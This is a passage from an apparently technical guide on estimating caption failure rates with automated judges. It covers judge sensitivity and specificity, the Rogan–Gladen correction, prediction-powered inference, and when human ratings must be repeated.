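METEOR was only about five percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o on single comparisons, but its ranking of the models was clearly worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to systematic bias. METEOR's estimate of a model's win rate was off by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o. Bias affects the ranking because errors that consistently favour certain models don't cancel over thousands of captions the way random errors largely do.

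CapArena-Auto is an automated test that compares a new model's captions of 600 photographs with those of three other models. GPT-4o, which is also given a human caption, judges all 1,800 pairs for about $4. People would need 71 hours at 142 seconds per comparison, which would cost about $1,280 at $18 an hour.

The resulting ranking has a 94.3% correlation with the human one. That figure measures agreement on the order of the models, and GPT-4o's individual verdicts matched people's on only about 63% of comparisons. Kendall's correlation is 0.824, which means that CapArena-Auto puts 83 of the 91 pairs of models in the same order as people do.

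These results validate the judge for detailed captions of unaltered photographs, but not for captions of adversarial images. They also come from choosing the better of two captions, so they don't give the judge's sensitivity or specificity for counting failures.

### 300 answers from an attack experiment

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They studied four vision-language models that answer short questions about images. An automated judge received each image and question, along with the stored correct answer and the model's answer, and marked the model's answer right or wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, it agreed with blind human judgments 99.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.98.

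The judge flagged all 147 answers that the human adjudicator considered wrong and passed 150 of the 153 considered correct, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 98%. With only 147 wrong answers, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 97.5%. All three mistakes were on answers from InternVL3.5-2B. Agreement was 96% on that model and 100% on the other three.

This is good evidence for a narrower task than judging captions, because the answers were short and the judge had a correct answer to compare them with. The attack was also unusual in that it changed a model's confidence while keeping its answer exactly the same, so the judge was never tested on the fluent descriptions of the wrong object that an attack on a captioning model produces. Measuring a judge's accuracy on such captions requires human ratings of them.

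### Correcting for known errors

An evaluator who knows a scorer's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true failure rate from the share of captions it flags. Let f be the true share of wrong captions, p the share flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged captions are the wrong ones that the scorer catches and the acceptable ones that it flags by mistake:

$$p = f \cdot Se + (1-f)(1-Sp)$$

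Solving for f gives

$$f = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models used as judges. (They estimate the share of correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in their version.)

If a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92 flags 30% of captions, the corrected failure rate is

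$$\frac{0.30 + 0.92 - 1}{0.90 + 0.92 - 1} = \frac{0.22}{0.82} = 26.8\%$$

With a specificity of 0.85, the same 30% would become 0.15/0.75 = 20%. A seven-point difference in specificity changes the result by almost seven points, because most captions are acceptable and the scorer could wrongly flag any of them.

Uncorrected rates also make models look more alike than they are. With the first scorer, true failure rates of 10% and 80% would appear as 16.2% and 73.6%. False alarms inflate the low rates, and missed errors lower the high ones. The two cancel only when about 44% of captions are wrong.

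The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited sample. If N is the number of captions scored, and the rated sample contains n_w wrong and n_a acceptable captions, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{f^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_w} + \frac{(1-f)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{n_a}}$$

With 10,000 scored captions and the 300 rated ones from the earlier table, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for the 300 ratings alone. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.75, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 5.1 points, and the evaluator would do better to report the human ratings alone.

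Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human ratings alone, assuming the judge can score an almost unlimited number of answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. If both are 90%, the correction helps only when the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier collection.

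The formula can also give impossible results. If the first scorer flags only 5% of captions, the estimate is −3.7%, because the scorer should falsely flag about 8% of captions even when none are wrong. The evaluator can report zero with an upper limit, but should also check whether the specificity measured on the sample applies to these captions.

### Why each model needs its own error rates

Suppose a scorer flags 30% of the captions from each of two models. If its sensitivity is 0.90 for both but its specificity is 0.92 for the first and 0.85 for the second, their true failure rates are 26.8% and 20%. Specificity could be lower for the second model if it writes longer captions, with more details for the scorer to misread.

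*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong. Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of this difference when Mistral Large was the judge. A negative number means that Gemma looked worse.

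| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the estimate worse, and its interval was narrow even though the direction was wrong. Separate corrections avoided this false certainty, but their interval was too wide to be useful because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers.

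Fiedler recommends reporting J = Se + Sp − 1 for every model, with a confidence interval. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For the biology answers it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so an evaluator who checked J would have known to be careful before comparing the models. A shared correction can still mislead when the difference in J is small. On the mathematics questions, the interval for that difference included zero, yet the shared correction made Gemma appear 8.9 points worse when the models were almost equal.

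These were text answers, but there is more reason for caution with adversarial images. Attacks change the kinds of errors in the captions, so a scorer's sensitivity can differ between attacks and between perturbation budgets, even for the same model.

The earlier test with six models, four attacks and three budgets has 72 combinations, so rating 300 captions for each would mean rating 21,600 captions. Rating 50 for each instead reduces the total to 3,600, or 600 per model, which takes 90 hours with three raters per caption. The evaluator can then combine the error rates for different attacks on the same model where they look similar, and rate more captions where they don't.

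### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the scorer's average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for any measurement that is cheap to predict with a program but expensive to get accurately from people. The scorer rates every item, people rate a small random sample of the same items, and the average difference between the two sets of ratings on that sample is the correction.

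Let ŷ be 1 if the scorer flags a caption and 0 otherwise, and let y be the raters' verdict on the same scale. With N scored captions and n rated ones, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \hat y_j\right)$$

Suppose a judge flags 30% of 10,000 captions, and the 300 captions in the earlier table are a random sample of them. The judge flagged 17 captions that the raters accepted and passed 8 that the raters considered wrong. The raters' rate minus the judge's rate is therefore (8 − 17)/300 = −3 percentage points, so the estimated share of wrong captions among the 10,000 is 30% − 3 = 27%.

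The raters alone would also have given 27%, because the judge happened to flag 30% of both the sample and the full 10,000. If it had flagged 33% of the 10,000, the estimate would have been 30%, because the judge's verdicts would suggest that the sample contained fewer wrong captions than the full set.

The method's advantage is a smaller standard error. If d is the share of captions on which the scorer and the raters disagree, and b is the average difference between them, the standard error is about

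$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - b^2}{n}}$$

(This treats the scored and rated captions as separate sets, which makes little difference when only 300 of 10,000 are in both.)

Here d is 25/300, or about 8%, so the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 from the ratings alone. The 95% interval narrows from about 22–32% to about 24–30%. Without the judge, people would have to rate about 670 captions instead of 300 to reach the same precision.

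Disagreement is easy to predict from error rates measured in a pilot. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the standard error in terms of sensitivity and specificity, using the relationship

$$d = f(1-Se) + (1-f)(1-Sp)$$

With a failure rate of 27%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, the scorer and the human raters disagree on about 8.5% of captions (d). An evaluator can use d to decide how many captions to rate.

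*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the judge disagreed with the raters on 30% of captions, the standard error in the example would be about 3.2 points, which is worse than using the ratings alone. A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the judge. A weight of 0 uses only the ratings, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the 300-caption example, the best weight is about 0.75, which lowers the standard error slightly, to about 1.6 points.

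The correction can change the conclusion as well as the interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) constructs an example in which a judge favours long answers and so finds no benefit from a feature that makes a chatbot write more plainly. A person then labels 15 random answers from each condition without knowing which condition they came from, and the corrected result shows that the feature helps. A scorer that favours long captions could similarly distort a test of an attack that shortens them.

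### Where the correction fails

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the rated captions are a random sample of the scored ones. If people rate only clear cases, the average difference will be too small. Lee and colleagues also show that the method becomes biased when the failure rate differs between the rated sample and the full test, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The Rogan–Gladen estimator remains unbiased in that situation, so it is more suitable when the rated captions come from a different attack strength. But it still requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets, and changing the attack may well alter them.

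A judge can also be too poor for any correction to work well. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate ratings for each model correctly found that Gemma was better, but it estimated the difference at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The true difference was 4.8 points, which is below that interval.

All these methods also treat the raters as right, so the correction would carry any misunderstanding of the rule over to all 10,000 captions.

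The methods also don't always save much work. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) used a closely related correction to evaluate summaries and answers to questions. The correction reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 7–13% with the scorers available then, which were mostly based on word overlap.

They proved that no other unbiased method could do better with the same scorer and the same ratings. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the scorer and the average human judgment of an item, and on the raters' noise. Let γ be the variance between different people's ratings of the same item, divided by the variance between items. Human ratings alone then require more judgments by a factor of

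$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

For judgments of whether an answer was correct, γ was about 0.95. One scorer had a correlation of 0.31 with human judgments of one system's answers, which gives a factor of 1.05, or about 5% fewer human ratings. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the number of ratings by about 33%. Even a perfect scorer would reduce it by only about 51%, because the evaluator would still need enough noisy ratings to check the scorer.

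Clearer questions can therefore help as much as better scorers. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to correct a summary instead of scoring its overall quality, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. With γ at 0.36, a scorer with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the number of ratings needed by about 47%. Asking a yes-or-no question under a precise rule might similarly reduce noise in caption ratings, though nobody appears to have measured this for adversarial images.

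### What to repeat after a change

A new scorer doesn't require new human ratings. As Fiedler notes, the evaluator can run the new judge on the captions that people have already rated. A new captioning model does require new ratings, unless the evaluator is willing to assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on its captions. The same reasoning covers the other changes an evaluator is likely to make:

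| What changed | Run the scorer again on | New human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, its version or its prompt | All saved captions, including the rated ones | None |
| Threshold | Nothing, if the scores were saved | None |
| Captioning model or its version | The new captions | A sample of the new captions |
| Attack or perturbation budget | The new captions | A sample from the new condition |
| Set of photographs | The new captions | A sample from the new set |
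| Definition of a wrong caption | All saved captions | The whole rated sample again |

If an evaluator tries twenty prompts for the automated scorer and keeps the one that best matches 300 human ratings, part of the scorer's apparent accuracy will be luck. Testing the final prompt on a separate set of rated captions that played no part in choosing it avoids this bias.

Unannounced updates can change a commercial judge as well as a captioning model. The evaluator can detect them by regularly running the judge on a fixed set of rated captions with the same prompt and settings. If the verdicts shift by more than the usual variation between runs, the evaluator should measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again.
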